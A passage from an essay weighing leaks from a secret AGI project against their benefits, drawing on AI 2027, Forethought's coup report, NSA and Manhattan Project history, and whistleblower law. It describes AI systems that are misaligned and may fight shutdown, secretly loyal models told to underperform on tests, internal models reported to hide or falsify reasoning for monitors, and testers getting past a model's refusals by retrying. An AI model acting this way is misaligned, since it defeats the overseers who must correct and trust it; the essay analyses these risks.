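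By then people believe the leak, and it has reached those with the power to act while they still have time. *AI 2027* has two endings from this point. In the one that seemed most plausible at the time of writing, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes some quick changes that remove the warning signs but not the problem, and Agent-4 becomes more careful. In the other, the company learns that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down. Even that shutdown may be too easy, since the AI Futures Project considers it plausible that such a system would fight back (*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, 2026).

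The leaked memo gives the committee grounds for concern but no proof that Agent-4 is working against the company. Nobody has proof at that point in the story, so a bolder leaker couldn't have supplied it. The leak may even have made it easier for the project to continue, because the government tells the public that OpenBrain was out of control but that much-needed oversight is now in place. The overseers then approve what the safety team had warned against.

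### Coups that need few human helpers

A reckless director may still want to know about a safety problem, but someone planning to seize power will try to hide the plan, and with advanced AI may need help from very few people who could expose it. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes three developments that could let a small group, or even one person, take over an established democracy. All three depend on AI far more capable than any that existed in 2025. Davidson later guessed, in the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, that the chance of such a coup in the United States was about 10%, a figure he called "very made up".

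One of these developments is singular loyalty, where AI systems are trained to obey only one leader. Even dictators now depend on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse orders, resign or talk to reporters. A leader who replaced them with singularly loyal AI systems would no longer face that limit. This could happen openly. The report describes a scenario in which a head of state insists, as tensions with a rival rise, that military robots obey the commander-in-chief. Engineers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict.

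An insider could probably prove that a robot army was designed to be loyal to the president, because developers write down how a system is supposed to behave and could test whether it carries out an unlawful order. It is less clear what a leak would add, since, as Davidson points out, a president building such an army would do so openly and claim good reasons throughout. He isn't sure that current US law forbids it. A leak would be most useful if it contradicted what officials had told the legislature, for instance with test records showing that the robots obeyed an order to arrest legislators.

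A secret loyalty is much harder to find. In a scenario described by Forethought, a chief executive replaces the project's engineers with obedient AI systems, then orders those systems to build a successor that is secretly loyal to the chief executive. Each generation builds the same loyalty into the next, until the military deploys systems that have it. Outsiders might never detect it, especially if the project's AI was much better than theirs.

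An insider's best chance of exposing a plot comes early. In 2025 the authors thought it would be very difficult to give a prominent AI system a secret loyalty without anyone noticing, because it would take so much technical work. Human engineers doing that work would leave behind instructions, training data and code changes. Davidson adds that if anyone kept a copy of the weights, a new test might expose the loyalty as much as five years later. The plotters would have to destroy or lock away this evidence, and colleagues might notice them doing so. Davidson suspects that the people who do a system's final training would be best placed to insert a loyalty, perhaps in an extra stage that they did not report. A colleague who came across that stage might be the only person able to raise the alarm.

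Proving what the extra stage was for would be harder. A written order, like the minister's in the earlier example, would be convincing, but odd behavior would not be enough, since AI systems also misbehave by accident. To settle the question, auditors would need the weights, the training data and the code, none of which an insider could safely give to a newspaper. The leak would have to prompt someone with legal authority to send the auditors in, and even they might fail if the country had only one advanced project. Its staff would know far more than the auditors about hiding loyalties, and any AI systems they lent to the audit might have the same hidden loyalty. If there were two rival projects, each could examine the other's systems.

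The third development is exclusive access, in which a few people can use much more powerful AI than anyone else. An executive might demand unmonitored access in order to work faster, and a head of state might demand it citing national security. They could use the AI to outmaneuver political opponents, hack into military systems or design weapons in secret. If the system were also secretly loyal to them, they could tell it to do badly on tests so that outsiders would underestimate it.

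Staff would notice if they lost access to the best system, and account records would show who still had access. But any classified project limits access, so the records wouldn't prove a bad motive. A leak could still do some good if it led the legislature to insist on its own access and on a full log of how others used the system. Those measures would make a coup harder whether or not anyone was planning one.

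Insiders also have fewer opportunities to leak as a project automates. In an invented example from the Forethought report, the US government puts all advanced AI development into one project in 2030, under a director called Nathan Reeves. He gradually replaces the researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. Dozens of teams can see him start doing this, but it looks like ordinary automation. He later orders the AI systems to make all their successors secretly loyal to him. That order would prove a plot, but by then there are no human engineers left to receive it and leak it.

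If a leak comes early enough, publicity may be particularly effective against a coup. Davidson draws on political scientist Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that military coups succeed by convincing soldiers that everyone else has already accepted the new rulers. A minority can win this way because soldiers who would rather resist don't know how many others feel the same. A front-page story published before the plotters move would give all the soldiers the same warning at once and let them see one another object. Publicity would be much less effective against an army made up mostly of machines.

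### What followed the NSA disclosures

The exposure of the NSA's phone-record program in 2013 led to real change, but slowly. On June 5 the *Guardian* published a secret court order, leaked by Edward Snowden, that required a Verizon company to give the NSA daily records of its customers' calls. The records covered numbers, times and durations, but not what people said. Few people doubted that the document was genuine, and the director of national intelligence acknowledged the program the next day.

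The document made it possible to challenge the program in court. In February 2013 the Supreme Court had dismissed a challenge to a different surveillance program because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the government was likely to intercept their communications. The American Civil Liberties Union was a customer of the Verizon company named in the order, so it could show that the NSA was collecting its records. In December 2013 one federal judge found the program probably unconstitutional, and another upheld it eleven days later. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled in *ACLU v. Clapper* that Congress had never authorized collection on such a scale. The court didn't decide whether the program was constitutional, and it declined to halt the program immediately because Congress was already debating what to do.

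Congress had been slow as well. In July 2013 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 205 against cutting off the program's funding. The legal provision behind the program was due to expire in June 2015, which forced a decision. On June 2 President Obama signed the USA Freedom Act, which left the records with the phone companies and required the NSA to get court approval to search them for specific terms. Bulk collection ended that November, nearly 30 months after the *Guardian*'s story.

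This history partly answers the worry that a leak would change little if the president already knew about the project. Obama knew about the program and at first defended it, but in 2014 he proposed ending the bulk collection. The leak brought in voters, plaintiffs and judges who had played no part in approving the program. It also made the program harder to defend in public for politicians who had accepted it in private.

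The change was limited, though. Congress kept a narrower version of the phone-record program for several years. In 2018 and 2024, it also renewed a separate law that lets the NSA collect foreigners' communications from American companies, although Snowden had exposed surveillance under that law too.

An AGI project would be harder to stop than the phone records program. Ending that program sacrificed little, since a federal oversight board had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which it made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Defenders of an AGI project could argue that stopping would let a rival state become dominant, and they might be right. A delay of 30 months was tolerable for call records, but a dangerous AGI launch might be days away. *AI 2027* allows only about two months between the leak and when humans probably lose their last chance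 of keeping control. Real events might move more slowly, but the normal pace of courts and legislatures would still be a serious problem.

### What employees told Axios

The closest recent case in AI involves private companies rather than a classified project. On November 24, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills 2026) reported that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the companies' internal debates said that the models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training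 new models. Several employees said that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, that the company's responsibility begins during training, and that it may slow down or hold back even if that hurts the company. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company denies that staff are worried.

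Part of this was already public. In August 2026, Anthropic had published a risk report describing "Model 2", which its staff used heavily and which it had no plans to release (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). The same month, OpenAI announced that it was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). The employees added how widespread the concern had become, how badly some internal tests had gone, and how little some of them trusted their executives. A company is unlikely to volunteer its employees' distrust in a risk report.

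It is hard to say what the article achieved. Anthropic's spokesperson said in the article that the company had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security, so publication can't have caused that delay. Any later slowdown at either company could have the same causes as the earlier ones, so its timing alone would not show that the article caused it.

The article also illustrates how much a leak's effect depends on the kind of evidence the leaker has. The Verizon order proved what the NSA was doing, so judges only had to decide whether it was lawful. The employees' central claim is a prediction about what their models might do, and other experts at the same companies disagree about how serious the problem is. Two dozen people saying the same thing is good reason for a legislature to investigate, but it doesn't establish who is right. Legislators could check a test record,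 or a memo showing that an executive had read a specific warning and overruled it.

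## What a leak could give to rivals and attackers

If the safety engineer's two reports appear in a newspaper, foreign intelligence officers can read them as easily as legislators can, and a rival laboratory will study them too. The laboratory would gain almost nothing from a sentence saying that the director overruled a warning, but it might gain a good deal from a page on the training method that made the system so capable.

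Only the harm a leak adds to what would have happened anyway counts against it. Suppose a rival would have discovered a leaked training method on its own in six months, and there is a 50% chance that its spies already have it. In expectation, the leak then gives the rival the method three months sooner. The added harm has to be estimated separately for each recipient. A criminal group with no spies in the project and no research staff might never have obtained the method without the leak, though it might also have no use for it.

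### A copy of the weights

Model weights contain all of a system's capability. In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI dismissed that year, compares the theft of an AGI's weights to Nazi Germany receiving a perfect copy of each bomb that Los Alamos built. The comparison may understate the danger, since a thief can copy the weights without limit, whereas a bomb works only once. A model with a trillion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) takes up one or two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

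Running a model also costs far less than training one. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute tested two Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, on simulated attacks against company networks. At advertised prices, one long attempt cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An AGI could need much more hardware than these models, which would keep some criminals from running it for a while but would not stop a state.

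A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw the model. AISI points out that a developer who releases weights gives up these options permanently. The model still has its refusal training, which teaches it to decline harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights can often undo this with some further training. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, AISI's testers got it to comply just by trying again. Leaked weights could be easier to misuse than released ones, because a project that built a system only for cleared staff might never have given it much refusal training.

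The value of a stolen copy usually fades. Aschenbrenner thought that stealing GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, would not have helped China much without the recipe for making it, and free models have since overtaken GPT-4. The exception is a system that can do AI research. He most fears a theft just before an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. A rival that had been far behind could use the stolen copies to build more advanced systems, and both sides might then drop their safety precautions to get ahead. The thief would also get any hidden flaw in the system without knowing what the original team had learned about it.

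### An algorithm as a saving in chips

A leaked algorithmic secret works like extra computing power. Suppose a rival has 100,000 chips, cannot buy more, and needs 90 days to train its best model. If the leaked method makes training three times as efficient, the rival can train an equally good model in 30 days. Or it can train for the full 90 days and get a model that would otherwise have needed 300,000 chips.

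*Situational Awareness* estimates that efficiency normally improves by about half an order of magnitude a year, or a factor of 3.2. At that rate, a threefold gain equals log₁₀(3) ÷ 0.5 ≈ 0.95 years of progress, or a little over 11 months. The two-page note in the earlier example, which cuts the necessary computing power by nine tenths, would equal two years. Aschenbrenner guesses that American controls on chip exports raise the cost of computing for Chinese laboratories about threefold. If he is right, a leaked secret that triples efficiency could cancel out that increase.

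He expected the secrets that American laboratories would develop on the way to AGI to be as useful, in total, as having 10 to 100 times more computing power. Some might be impossible to replace with any amount of computing power. In 2024 he thought developers were running out of text to train on, so larger clusters alone would soon stop producing better models. A rival without the technique for getting past that limit would be stuck, however many chips it had.

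These figures are upper estimates of what a rival gains. A leaked method may overlap with one the rival already uses, in which case the two gains do not multiply. It may also depend on data or software that the rival lacks. Only groups that train large models can use such a method, so extortionists would much rather have a model's weights than a note describing the method.

But a method can get out much more easily than a set of drives. Aschenbrenner compares algorithmic secrets to those of trading firms, where people told him that an hour's conversation could give away a firm's whole advantage. He estimates that only dozens of people at a laboratory need to know the details of a given breakthrough. Any of them could carelessly reveal it to a reporter in a single sentence.

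### The news that something works

Capability information can do harm even though it doesn't let anyone reproduce a system. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. Leaked weights or a full training recipe would be data hazards. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be all a skilled developer needs, even without the details. Bostrom adds that merely showing something is possible can help others achieve it, because they no longer risk spending years on a dead end.

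A single leaked sentence about an AGI project could help a rival. If the rival's researchers are divided between two approaches, and a newspaper reports that one approach has produced an AI system that does the work of a whole laboratory, the rival can move all its computing power to that approach. It could do this even if the article didn't explain how the system works.

An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to a dangerous possibility that was already public. The line in the earlier table about a system that can break into a power station's control network would not show criminals how to do it, but it would suggest where to look. Secrecy can draw attention too. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission. He concluded that the Allies were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. A government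 that reacts furiously to one paragraph of a leaked memo may likewise show its rivals that the paragraph is worth studying.

Leaking governance information also carries some risk, because rivals could copy how the project organizes its work. Bostrom calls this kind of risk a template hazard. For example, a leaked organization chart of an AGI project might show a rival how to divide its teams. The harm is probably small, since competitors can learn much the same from former employees and published histories of other projects.

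Leaked capability information could make an enemy stronger, which is called an enemy hazard, but the bigger danger may be what the enemy does out of fear. A rival government that learns an AGI is months away might spend more on its own project, try to steal the system, or sabotage the data center before anyone can use the AGI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argued that states will threaten such sabotage to stop each other from monopolizing superintelligence. A leak might also expose weakness. Bostrom suggests that the superpowers may have kept their intentions ambiguous during the Cold War because uncertainty deterred attack, and a leaked memo showing that an AGI project has stalled would remove some of a rival's uncertainty.

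The same facts can help defenders. If the operators of power stations learn that an AI system can break into their control networks, they can start securing them before anyone steals the system. Most capability leaks would therefore help both attackers and defenders, and whether a leak did more good than harm would depend on which side could act on it faster.

### How far behind the rivals are

A leak of technical information adds more harm the further behind its recipients are. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka (2026) reports both figures in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using an index that combines several tests. The research organization Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average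 lag of four months since January.

Open models lag further behind closed ones in hacking, the capability that worries security agencies most. AISI found in the summer that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released in the first nine months of 2025. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on a different set of tests.

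All these estimates count from the date a company released a model. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If Kokotajlo is right that companies typically have a capability for three to nine months before the public hears of it, the best Chinese open-weight model was six to twelve months behind the best secret one. The gap between the developers would be smaller if the Chinese model's makers were also holding back something better. An AGI project that released nothing could be further ahead.

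Chinese companies also owe some of their progress to American models. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic said in February that Chinese laboratories had conducted 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and Google described an attack that sent 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare. In September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory about Chinese companies distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies called the tactics "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" (Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*).

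The agencies accused six companies of distillation, but analysts also credit Chinese laboratories with getting more out of less computing power, according to *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026). In the LessWrong post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what China develops from its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. They ask what the gap would be if American companies slowed down. This distinction helps in judging a leak, because nobody outside a classified project could distill a system that was never put on sale. Rivals would lose one of their ways of keeping up, so a leaked method or set of weights would give them more than a similar leak from a company with millions of customers.

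### Who already has the secrets

Spies may have obtained some of the technical information before anyone leaks it. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). A jury convicted the engineer in January 2026. Insiders told Harris and Harris that state hackers were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. One researcher described a running joke that their lab was the leading Chinese AI lab, because China was probably spying on all its work.

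The companies now act as if the threat is real. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and put up tents inside its offices to shield some of the work, and that Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff to watch for risks among its own employees. Anthropic told investors in November that job applicants with false identities had targeted it and that it expected this to continue. That month, federal prosecutors charged a Russian man with surveilling the staff of a technology and defense firm in Palo Alto, but the case is weak evidence of a threat to AI secrets because prosecutors say the aim was to harass the company over its help to Ukraine (Miller, *Russian Accused of Surveilling US Tech Company Over Its Support of Ukraine*).

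None of these cases involves a proven theft of a leading model's weights. The insiders' claim that hackers regularly steal weights is the most alarming, but the insiders are unnamed and spoke before early 2024. Most of the laboratories have since improved their security somewhat. A reasonable guess is that a determined rival state has some of the algorithmic secrets of American companies and might have some of their weights. Stealing from a well-guarded state laboratory would be harder.

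Part of Kokotajlo's argument for openness, in his essay for the AI Futures Project, is that publishing a project's capabilities and safety case would mostly tell the Chinese government things it had already learned through spying or things that would not help it go faster. He also expects project leaders to exaggerate how much publishing would help China. Aschenbrenner argued a year earlier that losing algorithmic secrets was probably the most likely way for China to stay competitive, and that protecting them mattered more than having a cluster 10 or 100 times larger.

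Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner disagree less than this suggests. Kokotajlo expects the main rival to know what is happening "even if they don't have the weights and code", and he wants to keep the weights away from terrorists. So his reply holds for information about capabilities and governance, but it mostly doesn't answer Aschenbrenner's warning about algorithms and weights.

Events since 2024 fit Aschenbrenner's argument only partly. He expected American laboratories to pull far ahead of open models unless they leaked their secrets immediately, but by late 2026 the gap in public models was still only a few months. Perhaps the secrets leaked, or perhaps rivals found equivalent methods themselves; the public evidence doesn't show which. Either way, rivals seem to catch up with most methods within a year, which limits the head start a leaked algorithm can provide.

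But a few months could matter a great deal near the end of a race. Aschenbrenner thinks a project with a lead of one or two years would have time to make its system safe, while a lead of one or two months would leave no time for that. In the earlier example, the director launched a dangerous system because a rival was close behind. If a leak exposed that decision but also revealed the project's best training method, the rival would get closer, and the next director would have a stronger excuse to launch a dangerous system.

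Bostrom suggests that a military leader may be unable to keep more than about one generation of weapons secret, and that secrets may leak faster as its lead over rivals grows. If AGI is similar, a project that races far ahead mainly helps its rivals advance too. Some of the harm blamed on a leaker would then result from the decision to build so fast, and would have happened through spying even if no one had leaked.

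### What Soviet spies gained from the Manhattan Project

The best-documented theft of a technical secret by insiders gave the Soviet Union the atomic bomb perhaps a year or two sooner. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, physicists at Los Alamos, separately told Soviet agents how the American plutonium bomb worked. The first Soviet bomb, tested on August 29, 1949, was a close copy.

Historians' estimates of the time saved mostly range from six months to two years. David Holloway, whose *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) is the standard history, favors one to two years. The lower estimates rest on how the Soviet project worked. Lavrenty Beria, the secret police chief who ran it, distrusted both his spies and his scientists, so he often used the stolen documents to check results that Soviet physicists had worked out themselves. Those physicists were very good, and in 1951 they tested a design of their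 own that was lighter than their copy of the American bomb and nearly twice as powerful.

The main bottleneck for the Soviet bomb project was uranium. The Soviet Union had found little of it by 1945 and had to open mines and build a reactor before it could make enough plutonium for one bomb. The design Fuchs leaked could not speed up the mining. The equivalent bottleneck for AI is computing power, and a leaked algorithmic secret may help a rival more than Fuchs could because it can reduce the computing power needed. A method that cuts this by two thirds has the same effect as giving the rival three times as many chips. A copy of the weights would help even more, because the rival could skip the training.

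The atomic case also shows how powerful capability information can be. Soviet leaders had received intelligence about the Allied work since 1941, but Stalin made the bomb a top priority only after the United States used one on Hiroshima, which revealed the capability more forcefully than any spy could have. Two weeks after the bombing, he put Beria in charge of a crash program. Within days of the bombing, the US government also published the Smyth Report, a general account of how the project had made its materials. Soviet officials had the report translated and tens of thousands of copies printed. Some of what the spies supplied therefore soon became public anyway, so they contributed less than the volume of stolen documents suggests.

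A year or two was still a serious loss, because it meant Stalin had the bomb when the Korean War began in June 1950. Some historians think this made him more willing to approve the North's invasion. It is harder to say whether the world was worse off overall, because a longer American monopoly carried dangers too. Hall later said he acted because he feared such a monopoly.

### The Shadow Brokers

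In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began posting hacking tools obtained from the NSA. Nobody has publicly established who its members were. On April 14, 2017, the group released a set that included EternalBlue, a tool for breaking into computers through a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The NSA had reportedly used EternalBlue for more than five years.

Four weeks later, North Korean hackers used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted about a third of the National Health Service's hospital trusts, and auditors estimated that hospitals had canceled 19,000 appointments. Estimates of the total cost range from hundreds of millions of dollars to several billion. In June, Russian military hackers released NotPetya, which used the same tool.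 They aimed it at Ukraine, but it spread to companies around the world and wiped their computers. The White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion.

Some of that damage would have happened without the leak, because NotPetya could also spread by stealing passwords from infected machines. Russia and North Korea also had capable hackers who might have found other flaws. But the NSA's EternalBlue exploit worked on a huge number of machines, and neither state is known to have had it before the release, so the leak probably added billions of dollars in damage.

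In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese hacking group had been using versions of some of the NSA's tools since at least March 2016, a year before the release, apparently to spy on a small number of targets. The damage came when other states got the tools and used them recklessly, so anyone who had considered only whether the main rival already had them would have underestimated the harm of a leak. Similarly, even if Kokotajlo is right that China will learn most of an AGI project's secrets, that tells us little about what everyone else would do with them.

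The damage could have been much worse. Microsoft had fixed the flaw on March 14, reportedly after a warning from the NSA. That was a month before the release and two months before WannaCry, but many organizations had not installed the update. A British researcher accidentally found a way to stop WannaCry from spreading within hours of its outbreak. Leaked weights could not be fixed in a comparable way. Microsoft's update fixed one flaw for everyone who installed it, but a model that is good at finding flaws would keep finding others, and its developers could not update copies on other people's computers.

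The release did help accountability somewhat. It started an argument about whether the NSA should have told Microsoft about the flaw years earlier, and in November 2017 the US government published its rules for deciding which flaws to disclose. But a newspaper could have started the same argument without releasing the tool, by reporting that the agency had kept such a flaw secret for five years.

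### When officials predict disaster

Officials have repeatedly overstated the harm that leaked political documents would do. In June 1971 the Nixon administration asked the Supreme Court to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, arguing that publication would gravely damage national security. Erwin Griswold, the solicitor general who made that argument, wrote in 1989 that he had never seen "any trace of a threat" from the publication. Part of the reason is that the study ended in 1968, so its newest secrets were three years old, and that Ellsberg had held back four volumes on peace negotiations that he feared publication might disrupt.

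The Manning disclosures are a harder test because they were larger, more recent and much less selective. They included about 250,000 diplomatic cables and hundreds of thousands of military reports. In July 2010 Admiral Mike Mullen, the highest-ranking US officer, said that WikiLeaks might already have the blood of a soldier or an Afghan family on its hands. But at Manning's sentencing in 2013, the general who led the Pentagon's damage review testified that he knew of no one killed because the documents named them. Within days of the cables' publication, Defense Secretary Robert Gates had called their consequences for foreign policy "fairly modest."

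The leak did some harm. Ecuador expelled the American ambassador over one cable, and an Ethiopian journalist fled his country after WikiLeaks published another that named him. In 2020 a lawyer for the US government told a London court that some sources named in the documents had later disappeared, but that the government could not prove the documents were the cause. Sagar's warning that secrecy hides part of the damage applies here too, but less than usual, because prosecutors who wanted a long sentence for Manning had strong reason to present evidence of any death the leak had caused.

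For technical secrets, officials have sometimes made the opposite mistake. The Manhattan Project's official history, written in 1944, said that investigators had prevented spies from passing on any substantial amount of information. *Garwin on Strategic Security Challenges to the US* (Federation of American Scientists, 2017), which discusses a then newly public page of the history, notes that this was wrong. Soviet agents had penetrated the project effectively, although American counterintelligence officers had even worked undercover in hotels for years. In July 1949 the CIA judged that the first Soviet bomb would most probably be ready in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one eight weeks later.

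Incentives may explain both kinds of error. Officials who want to stop a newspaper from publishing a secret have reason to imagine the worst, while those whose own agency has lost one have reason to hope that little got out, and may not know of the loss at all. So a government's alarm before publication and its calm after a technical loss are both weak evidence of how much harm a leak does.

We can infer very little about leaking model weights from the good record of leaked political documents. A cable reporting what an ambassador thinks of a president can embarrass both of them, but a reader who wants to hurt someone still has to find the means, which the weights would provide. Documents also become less dangerous with time, since wars end, officials retire and informants can move. A copied model keeps every ability it had when it leaked, although it may be less dangerous compared with newer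 systems.

Even a long record of harmless leaks would not rule out a disaster. If 20 leaks of the same kind had each carried a 14% chance of disaster, there would still have been about a 5% chance that none caused one (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). There are no past leaks of AGI weights to judge from. The nearest comparisons are the leaks of the bomb design and the NSA's tools, and both did serious damage.

If an official says that publishing a memo about an overruled safety warning will get people killed, an editor can reasonably ask for specifics and doubt a vague answer. But the editor should not discount an official's warning about leaking model weights or a training method because officials were wrong about the Pentagon Papers.

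## Whether authorized channels would make a leak unnecessary

The earlier calculation, in which leaking the engineer's two safety reports saved about 12,000 lives in expectation, compared leaking only with staying silent. Suppose a complaint to a cleared committee would have a 15% chance of stopping the same launch. The complaint would save 7,500 lives in expectation (1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.15). Leaking would then save only about 4,500 more, and that gain would have to outweigh the harm from everything the leak gave to rivals.

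The engineer could also complain first and leak only if the complaint failed. If the two attempts were independent, trying both would stop the launch about 35% of the time (1 − 0.85 × 0.76). They probably aren't, because officials who ignore a complaint may also ignore press coverage. A complaint also takes time and identifies the engineer, who will be the first suspect if the same reports later reach a newspaper. Leaving aside any moral duty to try lawful routes first, the case for complaining first depends heavily on how fast those routes are and how often they work.

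### Three weeks to reach Congress

In the United States, the main authorized channel for reporting concerns about secret intelligence work is the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998. It lets employees and contractors of the intelligence agencies send Congress a complaint about an "urgent concern". The term covers a serious or flagrant problem, abuse or breach of law in an intelligence activity, a false statement to Congress, and a reprisal against someone who reported an urgent concern, but not a difference of opinion about public policy.

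Suppose the AGI project belongs to the NSA. The engineer takes the two reports, through secure systems, to the NSA's inspector general or to the inspector general for the whole intelligence community. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible. If so, the inspector general sends it to the head of the agency, who has seven days to forward it to the House and Senate intelligence committees. If the inspector general rejects the complaint or passes on an inaccurate version, the engineer may go to the committees directly, but must first notify the agency head through the inspector general and follow security instructions from the head or a designated security officer.

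If everyone meets the deadlines, the committees will have the reports within three weeks. They can then question the director in a closed session, demand the test records and threaten to cut the project's budget, but they can't order the director to cancel the launch.

They also have trouble telling anyone else. Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, who sat on the Senate committee, knew how the government was using the law behind the NSA's phone-record program. In 2011 they warned publicly that Americans would be angry when they found out, but they could not say what the government was doing. Legislators have two ways around this. The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in legislative proceedings, and Senator Mike Gravel relied on that protection in 1971 to read from the Pentagon Papers at a subcommittee hearing. Since 1976 the Senate has also had a procedure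 for publishing secrets over a president's objection, though it has never overruled a president this way. If a committee member used either route, the public could learn what a leak would have revealed without the engineer breaking any law.

The engineer's complaint might not meet the definition of an urgent concern. Because the director's order was lawful, the agency's lawyers might call the dispute a policy disagreement about how much risk to accept for the sake of a lead. The complaint would be far stronger if the director had also told the committees that every test went well, since the definition includes false statements to Congress.

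Training an AI system may not be an "intelligence activity" if the Department of Energy or a military command runs the project. Civilian employees outside the intelligence agencies can instead take classified concerns to an inspector general or to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that handles federal employees' complaints of reprisal. In some cases they can go straight to Congress. An engineer's options therefore depend on which agency runs the project, and an engineer at a company under secret direction may not know which agency that is.

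Fourteen days is also a short time for an office of lawyers and auditors to judge a dispute about AI. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that existing inspectors general have enough technical expertise, and suggests a special inspector general for the project, like those Congress created to oversee the 2008 bank bailout and the reconstruction of Afghanistan.

### What protects the engineer

Since 2014, a federal statute has barred intelligence agencies from punishing employees for lawful disclosures to an inspector general, an agency head or a member of an intelligence committee. Congress extended it to contractors in 2018. It covers reports of lawbreaking, abuse of authority and "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", so the engineer would not have to show that the director broke a law. It does not protect anyone who gives secrets to a journalist.

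Protection against reprisals is hard for intelligence employees to enforce. Most federal employees who suffer reprisals can take their case to an independent board and then to a court, but an intelligence employee has to complain to an inspector general and can then ask a panel of three inspectors general to review the result. The panel can only make a recommendation to the head of the agency, and the statute leaves enforcement to the president.

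An agency can also end a career by withdrawing a clearance. Another law forbids doing that as a reprisal, but the employee again has to appeal within the executive branch. Since the Supreme Court decided *Department of the Navy v. Egan* in 1988, judges have mostly refused to second-guess an agency's reasons for withdrawing a clearance.

Contractors for other agencies have better rights under a law that Congress passed as a pilot in 2013 and made permanent in 2016. They can take a reprisal complaint to an inspector general and sue in federal court if they have no remedy after 210 days. The law excludes contractors' work for intelligence agencies. It also uses the "substantial and specific danger" standard, which Hastings-Woodhouse thinks an AI engineer might struggle to meet because experts disagree so much about the size and timing of the risks. A one-in-twenty chance of an escape that would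 kill a million people is substantial, but an agency could argue that it isn't specific.

Other democracies don't necessarily offer more protection. Staff of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ can raise concerns through internal and oversight channels, but Britain's whistleblower law excludes them, so they can't use it to claim compensation for reprisals. In an authoritarian state, every official who could receive a complaint may answer to the leaders it concerns.

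### Laws written for AI companies

Ordinary American whistleblower law fits AI companies badly. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), which argues for stronger protection, OpenAI backed down after press coverage, not because a law required it to. Most state whistleblower laws protect only people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worry AI researchers aren't illegal.

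California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills the gap. It protects staff responsible for safety risks at companies that develop the most advanced models when they report a danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. But the danger has to be catastrophic, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

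SB 53 would do little for people working on a classified project. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal government activity, and no state can authorize anyone to disclose federal secrets. The law might still help an engineer whose company sells a version of the secret system, if the engineer could describe the danger in the commercial product without mentioning the government's involvement.

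The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect company staff who report a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody had broken a law. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Sayidali and colleagues note that this version also covers contractors, and argue that courts have never read "substantial and specific" to require an employee to wait for a catastrophe. Their argument addresses how severe a danger must be, but not Hastings-Woodhouse's worry about whether an uncertain danger would qualify.

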